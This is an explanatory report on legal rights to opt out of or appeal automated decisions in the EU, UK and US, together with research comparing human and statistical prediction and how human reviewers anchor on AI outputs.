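# Opting out of AI decisions in favour of human judgment: what follows for accuracy, fairness and trust

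## What does opting out of an AI decision mean, and who can do it now?

Opting out of an AI decision means choosing, before any decision is made, to have a human judge one's case instead of an AI system. The question arises wherever organisations let software decide on matters such as loans, jobs, insurance, school places and welfare benefits. Few laws give people this choice. More laws offer a weaker remedy, which lets people ask a human to review their case after the software has decided. The two arrangements bring different people to a human reviewer, and at different stages, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

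A woman applies for a loan on a bank's website by entering her income, rent and debts. A trained model turns these into a score, the bank compares the score with a cut-off, and she gets an answer within minutes. The bank has made a statistical judgment, a prediction or decision made by applying a fixed formula or a trained model to recorded data. *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists online loan decisions and recruitment tests marked by an algorithm as standard examples of decisions made without human involvement.

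Now suppose the bank adds a box to the form that she can tick to have a loan officer decide instead. If she ticks it, she has opted out. If she leaves it blank and asks a loan officer to reconsider after the model turns her down, she has appealed.

A loan applicant who appeals a model's decision knows more than one who opts out beforehand. The applicant who opts out has to guess what the model would have decided and may be giving up an approval, while the one who appeals has already been refused and usually has little left to lose. For the bank, opt-outs can come from any applicant, and the loan officer can review the application without a prior decision from the model, whereas appeals come from people the model has refused, and the officer will often know about the refusal from the start.

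A bank that offers either one runs a two-track system, in which a standard or automated process decides some cases and individual human judgment decides others. The bank's two tracks are the AI track and the human track. The default is the track applicants get if they choose nothing. In this example it is the AI track, though the bank could equally have started everyone with a loan officer and offered the model to people who wanted a faster decision.

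### Rights that are easy to confuse with an opt-out

A "right to human decision" can take several forms. *The right to human decision*, a legal and ethical analysis, distinguishes a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out in favour of a human, and a right to exclude machines entirely from particular kinds of decision. It lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed some version. Much of that endorsement is in ethics guidelines, which an applicant cannot enforce in court.

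Exclusion works without any choice by the person concerned. France came close to it in 1978, when its data protection law barred court decisions that assess human behaviour from resting solely on automated processing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). A French defendant did not have to ask for a human judge and could not waive one. Because of the word "solely", a judge could still consult a computer's output.

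Some rules only require an organisation to keep a human involved. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for instance, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use, and the high-risk category includes systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) describes a deal that delays the start of the duties on such systems to 2 December 2027. A rule like this may improve a bank's decisions, but a loan applicant cannot use it to have her file moved to a loan officer, and she may never learn who oversaw the system or how.

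All of these categories assume that people can tell a human decision from a machine's. *The right to human decision* warns that the distinction is already unclear and that mixed human-AI decision-making will make it less clear. A loan officer who sees the model's score before opening the file is formally a human decision-maker. How much independent judgment the officer exercises is an empirical question, and the law has its own tests for it.

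### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known legal rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people a "right not to be subject to" decisions that rest "solely on automated processing, including profiling", and that have legal effects or affect them "similarly significantly". Profiling here means using personal data to analyse or predict things about someone, such as their finances or performance at work. The article therefore applies only if there is a decision, no human meaningfully takes part in it, and the consequences are serious enough. The loan applicant clearly meets the last condition, because the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

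In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union widened the reach of Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, computes scores but leaves the lending to others, so it could argue that it made no decisions. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just by buying its scores from another company.

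According to Rijo, the article allows solely automated decisions only where they are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, where EU or national law authorises them, or where the person gives explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must provide safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. An organisation can use especially sensitive information, such as health data or ethnicity, in solely automated decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

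These safeguards amount to an appeal. The text doesn't specify when the human intervention must happen, but people can contest a decision only after it has been made. Only the consent exception offers something closer to an opt-out. Consent under the GDPR has to be freely given, so a bank that relies on it needs another process for applicants who refuse, while a bank that relies on the contract exception does not. Because the bank picks the legal ground, it also decides whether applicants have any choice at the start.

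Lawyers have long disagreed about what the words "right not to be subject to" mean. On one reading, they prohibit an organisation from automating a significant decision unless an exception applies, whether or not anyone complains. On the other, they create a right that each person must claim, much like the right to object in the preceding article, and an organisation may automate until someone does so. The article's place in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights favours the second reading. The consent exception supports the first, because a bank would hardly need an applicant's explicit consent if her silence were enough. The ICO's guidance on the British version of the article has elements of both readings. In it, the ICO tells organisations that they "must not" take such decisions outside the exceptions, but also gives them a month to answer a person's request not to be subject to one.

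In guidelines adopted in 2017, data protection authorities interpreted the rule as a prohibition rather than a right that people must claim, and Barczentewicz notes that the Court of Justice endorsed the same approach in SCHUFA. This is now the better reading of EU law. In practice, it affects people who do nothing, because the organisation has to justify subjecting them to AI decisions, whereas they would be subject to those decisions by default if they had to claim a right.

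People must know that a decision was automated before they can use the safeguards. The GDPR requires organisations to disclose automated decision-making and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied. An organisation that claims trade secrecy must put that claim to an authority or a court rather than simply refuse to answer. Rijo observes that most people find out about an automated decision only by requesting the data an organisation holds on them, which suggests that many others never find out.

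### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Commission's version drops the phrase "right not to be subject" and instead permits significant decisions based solely on automated processing only in the three excepted situations.

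EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the Commission's proposed wording turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. That overstates the effect of the wording, since "may, only where" still forbids everything outside the exceptions. EDRi's stronger objection is that the Commission would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a human could have taken the same decision.

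That clause affects how many decisions the contract exception covers. A loan officer could, in principle, decide any loan. If that possibility means automation isn't necessary, the exception covers almost nothing, and banks have to rely on consent, which gives applicants a choice. If the possibility is irrelevant, the exception could cover most online lending, and applicants can only appeal. EDRi fears that automation would become the default in employment, credit and access to services. Barczentewicz, who wants the GDPR's enforcers reined in, considers the clause the most useful clarification in the Commission's rewrite of the article.

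The member states have pulled the text back towards the existing wording. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported in March that a first compromise draft had removed the Article 22 change. The change returned in a milder form in the 21 May draft from the Council of the EU (2026), where national governments negotiate EU laws. That draft restores the "right not to be subject" and keeps the point about contracts only in a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but is not binding. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note of 11 June, records no further change to the article in the next draft. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that national ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating mandate on 21 October. The text had been redrafted again by then, so the mandate may differ in detail from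 the June wording.

The two European Parliament committees in charge published a joint draft report in June that largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The full Parliament has not yet taken a position, and talks between the institutions cannot start until it does. Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, wrote on 23 November that the responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, hoped for that position in the first quarter of 2027. Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser, expected the negotiations to take longer than planned. For now, Article 22 remains in force as the EU adopted it in 2016.

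### The United Kingdom since February 2026

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, from 5 February 2026. Rijo says the UK moved in the opposite direction from the EU default by letting organisations take significant automated decisions as long as they provide safeguards. The older restrictions survive mainly for special category data, which covers sensitive information such as health and ethnicity.

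Article 22A defines the decisions in question as those with no meaningful human involvement and with a legal or similarly significant effect. Article 22B contains the remaining restrictions, including the one on sensitive data. Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows the government to adjust the details by regulation, including what counts as meaningful involvement.

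A bank can therefore use AI by default to decide a loan application from a woman in Leeds, and it no longer needs her consent or a contractual necessity to do so. She can ask for a human after the decision, but the new articles give her no general right to insist on one beforehand.

### The United States

The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* is the fullest official statement of an opt-out. It says that people should be able to opt out of automated systems "in favor of a human alternative, where appropriate", and that nobody should be disadvantaged for doing so. It calls for clear notice, a human route no more burdensome than the automated one, and published statistics on who chose it. It treats appeal as a separate entitlement, which it calls human fallback. It also calls for human consideration before any high-risk decision in fields such as sentencing and medical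 care, whether or not the person asks for it. One of its examples is an unemployment benefits system in Colorado that required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone. Applicants without a smartphone could find no human alternative, and some lost access to benefits.

The Blueprint was not binding, but the Office of Management and Budget adopted part of it in March 2024, when it told federal agencies to let people opt out, where practicable, of AI that affected their rights. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind that instruction. The memorandum that replaced the instruction in April 2025 kept human review and appeal but dropped the opt-out. The Blueprint is now on an archived website.

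States have gone further, and California has gone furthest. Its privacy regulator finalised rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" in July 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about finance and lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A business that uses such technology must notify people beforehand and let them opt out without giving a reason.

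The exceptions in section 7221 of the regulations remove much of the right to opt out. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. That reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, must consider it together with any information the person supplies, and must have the authority to change the decision. A separate exception covers hiring and admissions if the business uses the tool only to assess a person's ability to perform at work or in an educational programme, and if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers the allocation of work and pay. An employer that qualifies for either of these last two exceptions does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal under the section.

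Borrowers face a different gap, because the California privacy statute behind the rules does not cover personal information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That federal financial privacy law covers much of what a bank collects from someone seeking a consumer loan. The rules also exclude systems that only inform a human who has the knowledge and authority to decide, so a loan officer may still see such a system's score for an applicant who has opted out.

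Colorado's SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, replaces the state's 2024 law on AI systems. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), describes a right to appeal an adverse outcome by requesting "meaningful human review and reconsideration", but lists no right to opt out. In one respect the act covers more decisions than California's rules, because it applies where technology "materially influences" a decision about matters such as a job, a loan, insurance or public benefits, even if a human formally makes it. The organisation must also explain in plain language, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, what part the technology played. The attorney general enforces the act and, until 2030, must first give an offender 60 days to fix the violation where that is possible. The act creates no new right for individuals to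 sue.

Some older state privacy laws, such as Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act and the Colorado Privacy Act, let residents opt out of profiling that feeds into legally or similarly significant decisions. Neither act requires a human to decide instead. Both also exclude job applicants and the financial institutions that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers, so the applicants discussed most often in connection with automated decisions cannot use the opt-out.

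New York City's Local Law 144 looks like an opt-out at first sight. The city has enforced it since July 2023 against employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. They must commission a yearly bias audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice has to include instructions for requesting an alternative selection process or an accommodation. But the city's implementing rules add that nothing in them requires an employer to provide an alternative process. A candidate may ask, and the employer may decline. (Disability law can separately entitle a candidate to an accommodation.)

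### What an applicant can invoke

The table shows how these laws apply to two people, one applying for a consumer loan from a bank and the other for a job, when software alone makes the decision.

| Place | Loan applicant | Job applicant |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Can refuse automation if the bank relies on consent; can appeal if it relies on consent or contract | The same, depending on the employer's legal ground |
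| United Kingdom | Can appeal | Can appeal |
| California, from 2027 | Often outside the rules; where they apply, an opt-out or an appeal, as the business prefers | Neither, if the hiring exception applies; otherwise an opt-out or an appeal, as the business prefers |
| Colorado, under SB 26-189 | Can appeal after an adverse outcome, unless the lender is exempt | Can appeal after an adverse outcome |
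| New York City, under Local Law 144 | Not covered | Can request another process, which the employer may refuse |

Most of the rows include an appeal. Only a few allow a human decision from the outset, and in each of those the organisation controls whether the applicant can have one. The European bank does this through its choice of legal ground, the Californian business by choosing between an opt-out and an appeal, and the New York employer through its answer to the request. Organisations have an obvious reason to prefer appeals, because they need human reviewers only for people who complain after the software turns them down.

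## Are people or statistical models more accurate at judging individual cases?

A loan applicant who opts out of a formula's decision gets a loan officer's judgment instead, which may be more or less accurate. Psychologists have compared such judgments for almost a century, and the formula has usually been at least as accurate as the person. None of the comparisons tested an opt-out or an appeal. Most compared a person working alone with a formula working alone, on cases that neither had chosen. They measure the average difference in accuracy, which may not hold for people who choose to opt out, and they provide little evidence about officers who have already seen the formula's score.

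### From parole boards to meta-analyses

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age, offence and earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that prison psychiatrists, who also made predictions, did slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided.

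Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed about 20 studies comparing people's predictions with a formula's in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula did at least as well in every study, once later critics had corrected the statistics in one. Researchers in this field call any judgment a person makes in their head "clinical", whether the person is a psychiatrist or an admissions tutor. In a typical study, from 1943, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after reading each student's test scores, personality inventory and eight-page form, and then interviewing them. The formula used only an aptitude score and school grades. It was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

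Meehl asked only how best to combine information once someone has gathered it. Grove and Lloyd, in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, regard this distinction between gathering and combining as crucial. A formula can take a psychiatrist's impression as one of its inputs. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, most of the inputs were such clinical ratings. The scale correctly identified 85% of the patients who did not improve, while the psychiatric staff identified 49%. Meehl also confined his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a borrower will repay. He thought human expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

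*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour. It counted a study as a clear win for one side if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. Formulas had 64 clear wins, people had eight, and the other 64 studies were roughly level. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the method of analysis, people's share of clear wins ranged from 6% to 16%.

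In most of these studies, people had all the information the formula used and more, and they never had less. Grove and Meehl found no profession or type of prediction that linked the eight studies in which people were more accurate, so these results don't identify a field where people should be left to decide. The two researchers suspect that the results came from a mixture of chance and the extra information.

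Recht summarises a 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, which covered 56 years of research on clinical judgment and found a similar pattern in 48 comparisons. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 paper by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, examined hiring and university admissions using 25 samples from 17 studies.

| Review | Comparisons | Formula ahead | About equal | Human ahead |
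|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues, 2000 | 136 studies | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006 | 48 comparisons | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| Kuncel and colleagues, 2013 | 25 samples | 24 samples, by any margin | No separate category | 1 sample |

The one case in the last row where people were more accurate came from faculty ratings of 38 students. For job performance, formulas had an average correlation of 0.44 with later results, against 0.28 for the experts, many of whom knew the job and the organisation well. (A correlation of 0 means that a prediction is useless, and 1 means that it is perfect.) The gap was smaller for promotion, at 0.42 against 0.36, and for university grades, at 0.58 against 0.48. There was almost no gap for other academic results, such as finishing a degree. Under the strictest correction for formulas that fit their original sample too closely, the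 formulas lost their advantage on two of the five outcomes but did not fall behind the experts on any.

Even formulas, the better method, leave most of the outcome unexplained. Squaring the correlations for job performance shows that formulas account for about 19% of the variation and experts for about 8%, so an applicant whom the formula rejects may well have been good at the job.

The reviews mostly cover simple formulas, such as regression equations, weighted sums, tables and even single cut-offs, usually applied to a modest number of coded facts. Kuncel and colleagues searched for studies only up to 2008. Modern models that read interview transcripts or medical files work differently, so their accuracy needs to be tested separately.

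### Why a crude formula can beat an expert

Recht argues that the result follows almost by definition from the way researchers keep score. Suppose a bank sorts its past borrowers into groups with identical recorded data, and that in one group a share *q* of the borrowers repaid. Someone now assigns everybody in the group a probability of repayment, *p*. The usual score is the squared difference between *p* and the outcome, which is 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who did not. Averaged over the group, it comes to

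*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term on the right is error that nobody can remove using the recorded data alone. The second is zero when *p* equals *q*, so the best possible prediction for each borrower is the repayment rate of the group. A formula estimates that rate directly. A loan officer with the same data can beat the formula only if she knows something that isn't in the data or if the formula's estimate is wrong.

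In practice officers don't settle on one number. Their estimates for the same applicant differ, because one officer is stricter than another or because the same officer is more tired on Friday than on Monday. This unwanted variation is noise. Bias is the average error in one direction, as when a lender's estimates run too high across the board. Leaving aside the error no one can remove, the two combine as follows:

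mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Loan officers whose estimates are right on average can still be less accurate than a biased formula. If their estimates vary around the right answer with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this noise gives an officer picked at random a mean squared error of 100. A formula that is always 6 points too high has a mean squared error of 36. Once the bank noticed the bias, it could also correct the formula by subtracting 6 points, but it couldn't subtract the noise from a single officer's estimate.

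Averaging several officers' estimates reduces noise. If the officers err independently, the mean of three estimates has a squared noise of about 33, just under the formula's 36. But a bank would have to pay three officers to read each file, and normally only one officer reads the file of an applicant who opts out.

Much of the noise comes from inconsistent weighting. An expert might give work history great weight for one candidate and hardly any for the next. Researchers can test whether such changes reflect insight by fitting an equation to the expert's own past judgments and applying it mechanically. Kuncel and colleagues report that such an equation regularly predicts outcomes better than the expert it came from. The equation uses only the expert's average weights, so the expert's departures from those weights must, on balance, have made the predictions worse.

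Experience improves accuracy less than one would expect. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) found that more experienced clinicians were more accurate by only 0.12 of a standard deviation. A bank that assigned its most senior loan officers to applicants who opted out of AI decisions could expect a modest gain in accuracy at most.

The comparison also depends on how mistakes are scored. Squared error penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, but a doctor may reasonably consider one worse than the other. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that differences between doctors and diagnostic rules probably arise because they require different amounts of evidence before calling a result positive. A doctor who requires less evidence will send more healthy patients for tests but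 miss fewer sick ones. Which method is better therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which a single accuracy figure doesn't measure.

### Bail and reoffending

Bail is a good test because New York law requires judges to predict essentially one thing, whether the defendant will return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of more than 750,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained a machine-learning model on the defendant's charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

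Comparing the model's choices with the judge's across all cases requires guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. If the model would release a man whom the judge jailed, there is no record of how he would have behaved, and the judge may have seen something alarming in the courtroom that isn't in the file.

Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and cases are assigned to them more or less at random. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known. They then used the model to select the riskiest of these for jail, until the total share of defendants jailed matched that of a stricter judge. Fewer of the defendants who remained free missed court than of those the stricter judges had released. This comparison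 doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, because the model is only used to move people from release to jail.

Their best-known figures, however, depend on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar records. On that assumption, the model could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. The first method gives firmer support for the claim that the model ranked risk better than the judges did. The percentages estimate the effect of a full change of policy, which no court tried.

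Judges made errors in clear cases as well as borderline ones. They released about half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then missed court. The researchers also built a model to predict the judges' decisions, and it too outperformed the judges, even though only the judges had met the defendants. The finding that equations fitted to experts' judgments outperform the experts therefore holds for bail as well.

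The evidence on predicting reoffending is more mixed. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) recruited people online who had no legal training and showed them short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, with seven facts about each. Individual participants were right about 62% of the time, and a majority vote of 20 people was right 67% of the time. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, was right 65% of the time.

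This is evidence mainly against COMPAS, though many readers took it as evidence against algorithms in court. Dressel and Farid found that a formula with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, did as well as COMPAS. The rise from 62% to 67% is also what one would expect when the noise in 20 people's judgments averages out, but few defendants are assessed by 20 judges.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and got nearly the same result. The original participants had learned after every answer whether they were right, which let them adjust to how often this group of defendants reoffended. A judge might wait years for that information, or never get it. When Lin and colleagues removed this feedback, people were much less accurate than the algorithms. Algorithms were also more accurate when both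 sides had more information, and in all three of the other datasets in the study. The later study is the better guide to a courtroom, where files are long and feedback is poor. Dressel and Farid's result still holds for the case they tested, in which laypeople had a few strongly predictive facts and feedback after every answer.

### Newer evidence from hiring, lending, medicine and law

For *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues advertised three real technology jobs in the United States in 2024 and collected 1,019 recorded interviews. A commercial tool scored the transcripts, and four professional recruiters watched or listened to the recordings and scored them on the same criteria. About a year later, the researchers looked up the candidates on LinkedIn.

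The tool's scores predicted whether candidates would find a new job or role better than the recruiters' scores did. Candidates whom the tool scored one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have found one, compared with 3.9 points for the same difference in recruiters' scores. Among candidates who had been unemployed, the figures for finding work were 7.9 points for the tool and 1.2 for the recruiters. When both scores were included in one equation, the recruiters' scores added almost nothing to the prediction.

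The result is weaker than the paper's headline claim that the tool predicts success "substantially better". The researchers registered the two outcomes above in advance, and for both, the gap between the tool and the recruiters is significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard. The gap is clearer for a third outcome, holding a senior post, which they had not registered. The tool's scores explain only about 1% to 3% of the variation in any of the three outcomes. Finding a job somewhere within a year is also a rough proxy for being good at one, partly because the other employers who made those hires may use similar software.

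The study is more convincing about why the recruiters struggled. When all four scored the same 100 candidates, their scores had a correlation of 0.66. Avery and colleagues call that a high level of agreement, but it means that roughly a third of the variation in scores depended on which recruiter did the scoring. Recruiters' scores also drifted over the working day, and their late scores predicted outcomes less well than their early ones. Their marks for a candidate's first answer had a correlation above 0.8 with their marks for every later answer, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the tool. The later marks added almost no predictive power for the recruiters but steadily added some for the tool. This suggests that the recruiters had largely made up their minds after one question, though some of the correlation may reflect candidates who were good or bad throughout.

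The tool had learned from more than 125,000 interviews rated by human experts. Like the equation fitted to an expert's past judgments, it was built to reproduce human ratings, so its advantage may come less from detecting things that people miss than from applying their standards consistently. Its rankings still differed from the recruiters'. Men made up 48% of the tool's top quarter and 63% of the recruiters', while under-represented minorities made up 37% of the tool's and 30% of the recruiters'. The researchers found no sign that either set of scores predicted outcomes better for one sex or ethnic group than for another.

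*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) is often cited alongside this work, but it tested how well human recruiters choose using AI interviews, not how well AI chooses by itself. About 37,000 applicants for a developer job were randomly assigned to either résumé screening or an interview conducted by AI, and human recruiters chose the finalists in both groups. In the AI-interview group, 54% of finalists passed the final interview, compared with 34% in the résumé group. With 35 finalists in each group, that is a difference of seven people, which is within the margin of error. Two of the four authors work for the company that sells the AI interviewer. At most, the experiment suggests that recruiters choose better from AI interviews than from résumés.

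Evidence from lending is closer to the loan applicant's choice. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports on a car lender that randomly assigned applications to an algorithm or to human underwriters. The algorithm's loans were 10.2% more profitable and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The algorithm and the underwriters did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the algorithm did better on complex ones. People who think their finances are too complicated for a computer might expect the reverse. The lender used a conventional scoring algorithm, so the result extends the older literature to a live business but does not test the newest models.

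*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested large language models and doctors on 304 very hard published medical cases. The model or doctor started with a brief summary and had to ask for further history and tests. A Microsoft system built on OpenAI's o3 model correctly diagnosed 80% of the cases, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists working without colleagues, reference books or search engines, and the cases were teaching puzzles from a leading journal, so the gap is weak evidence about ordinary complaints at an ordinary clinic. But the system chose its own questions and tests, which shows that software can handle more than coded facts and simple questions. OpenAI has since released much stronger models than o3.

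Legal rulings often have no later outcome to score them against. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the language model GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges did roughly the opposite. Someone who believes judges should apply precedent strictly will say the model judged better, but a believer in equity may disagree, so people have to agree on what a correct ruling is before they can rank the two by accuracy.

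### Broken legs

Meehl himself supplied the best-known exception. A table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put his chance of going near zero, while the table, which doesn't account for the injury, still gives 90%. Loan files contain similar cases. A person who learns that an applicant signed a contract yesterday for a job starting on Monday, or that the debts on her credit record belong to a stranger with the same name, should judge the case more accurately than the model.

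Meehl accepted that people can notice exceptions to a statistical table's predictions. But he argued that anyone who claims to have spotted one is making a prediction, and that others can count how often such predictions come true. If they come true less often than the table's, people should ignore the claim, however sure the person making it feels.

The earlier example of the loan officers shows how accurately a person must spot exceptions to beat a formula. Suppose that one applicant in 100 has a decisive fact missing from her file, which throws the formula off by 90 points. The formula's mean squared error rises from 36 to about 117. An officer who catches every such case and never wrongly sees an exception keeps her error of 100, so she is more accurate than the formula. She becomes less accurate than the formula if she misses more than about a fifth of the exceptions, or if she catches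 them all but wrongly sees one in more than about one ordinary case in 480. These numbers are invented, but whenever real exceptions are rare, there are far more ordinary cases in which an officer could wrongly see one.

Few direct counts exist of how often people correctly spot a decisive fact that a formula leaves out, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. Kuncel and colleagues cite research finding that human judgments typically add little or no predictive information to what a simple formula extracts from the same facts. In most of the 136 studies that Grove and colleagues pooled, people had extra information in which to find such a fact, but they were still seldom more accurate than the formula. Aka and colleagues cite earlier work by Hoffman and others, which found that managers who overrode a hiring algorithm's recommendations hired people who performed worse. Those managers had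 seen the algorithm's advice, however, so they were not judging alone.

These studies don't prove that people miss real broken legs, because a handful of correct catches among hundreds of routine cases would barely change the average, and false alarms could cancel them out. The studies do count against hunches, such as a sense that a defendant looks trustworthy or that a candidate has something special. Unlike a hunch, a broken leg is something a second person could check and would interpret the same way. A new employment contract meets that standard, but a firm handshake doesn't. Organisations can also take such facts into account without having a person decide the case, by adding a question to the form, since Grove and Meehl point out that a formula can include whatever facts the experts say they rely on.

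People might also do better on cases unlike those the model learned from. Recht notes that statistical rules become less accurate as populations change, and that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades although they stop being useful within years. Missing data cause similar problems, for example when a recent immigrant has no credit history. Kuncel and colleagues, however, found no evidence that changes in jobs had ever made a hiring formula less accurate than the experts. They argue that a simple weighted sum keeps working as long as each factor is still related to the outcome in the same direction.

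That argument is sound for a sum of a few well-understood factors. It is weaker for a model with hundreds of inputs, where nobody may know which patterns the predictions depend on. But an unfamiliar case does not by itself favour the human. A loan officer's sense of who repays also comes from past borrowers, usually far fewer than the model was built on, and if the new applicant resembles none of them, the officer is guessing too. She has the advantage when she has the time and means to find out something relevant, by telephoning the employer or asking for foreign bank statements.

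## Does the human reviewer judge independently of the machine?

Opting out of an AI decision secures a separate human judgment only if the reviewer doesn't just copy the AI's answer. Much depends on whether and when the reviewer sees that answer. A bank can hide the model's score from its loan officers (blind review), show them the score along with the file (AI-first review), or reveal it after they have recorded their own view (judgment-first review). An opt-out could use any of the three. An appeal is usually AI-first, because the reviewer tends to know that the model rejected the applicant.

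### Seeing the AI's answer before or after judging

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters if people judge a case before or after seeing the AI's rating. They gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. Participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also rated each defendant. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment with the rating off the screen. The other group gave their own judgment first.

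| Share of participants who judged correctly | AI's answer first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, both cases, own judgment | 63% | 35% |
| AI wrong, own judgment | 37% | 66% |
| AI wrong, when confirming or changing its rating | 34% | 43% |

In the first two rows, the people who judged first had not yet seen the AI's rating of that defendant, so their figures show roughly how blind reviewers would do. They did much better than the other group when the AI was wrong and much worse when it was right.

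Which order produces better decisions overall therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If each person's two answers in the first row were independent, people who saw the AI's rating first got about 80% of those cases right, and people who judged blind got about 59% right. On that rough estimate, blind review is more accurate only if the AI is right in fewer than about 59% of cases. The AI in the experiment was right in two cases out of three.

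The last row is discouraging for judgment-first review. Once the wrong rating appeared, the share of correct answers among people who had already judged the case fell from 66% to 43%, and they were no longer significantly more accurate than the other group. Only 25 of the 150 participants endorsed the AI's wrong rating, while 67 settled on "medium", which neither the AI nor the witnesses supported. In a second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, the AI sometimes pointed to guilt when the witnesses pointed to innocence. In those cases, people who had seen its rating put the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 for people who hadn't.

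Other experiments give more support to having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the machine's. Agudo and colleagues cite work by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they made a forecast, saw the algorithm's, and then forecast again. They were less accurate when they saw the algorithm's forecast first or not at all.

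Public bodies mostly show reviewers the AI's output first. Prison officials in Catalonia, for example, see a reoffending risk rating from a system called RisCanvi and then confirm or change it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials might have reached the same ratings by themselves in most cases, so the figure doesn't prove that they defer to the system. Nobody can tell whether they do, because they are never asked for their own view before they see the rating.

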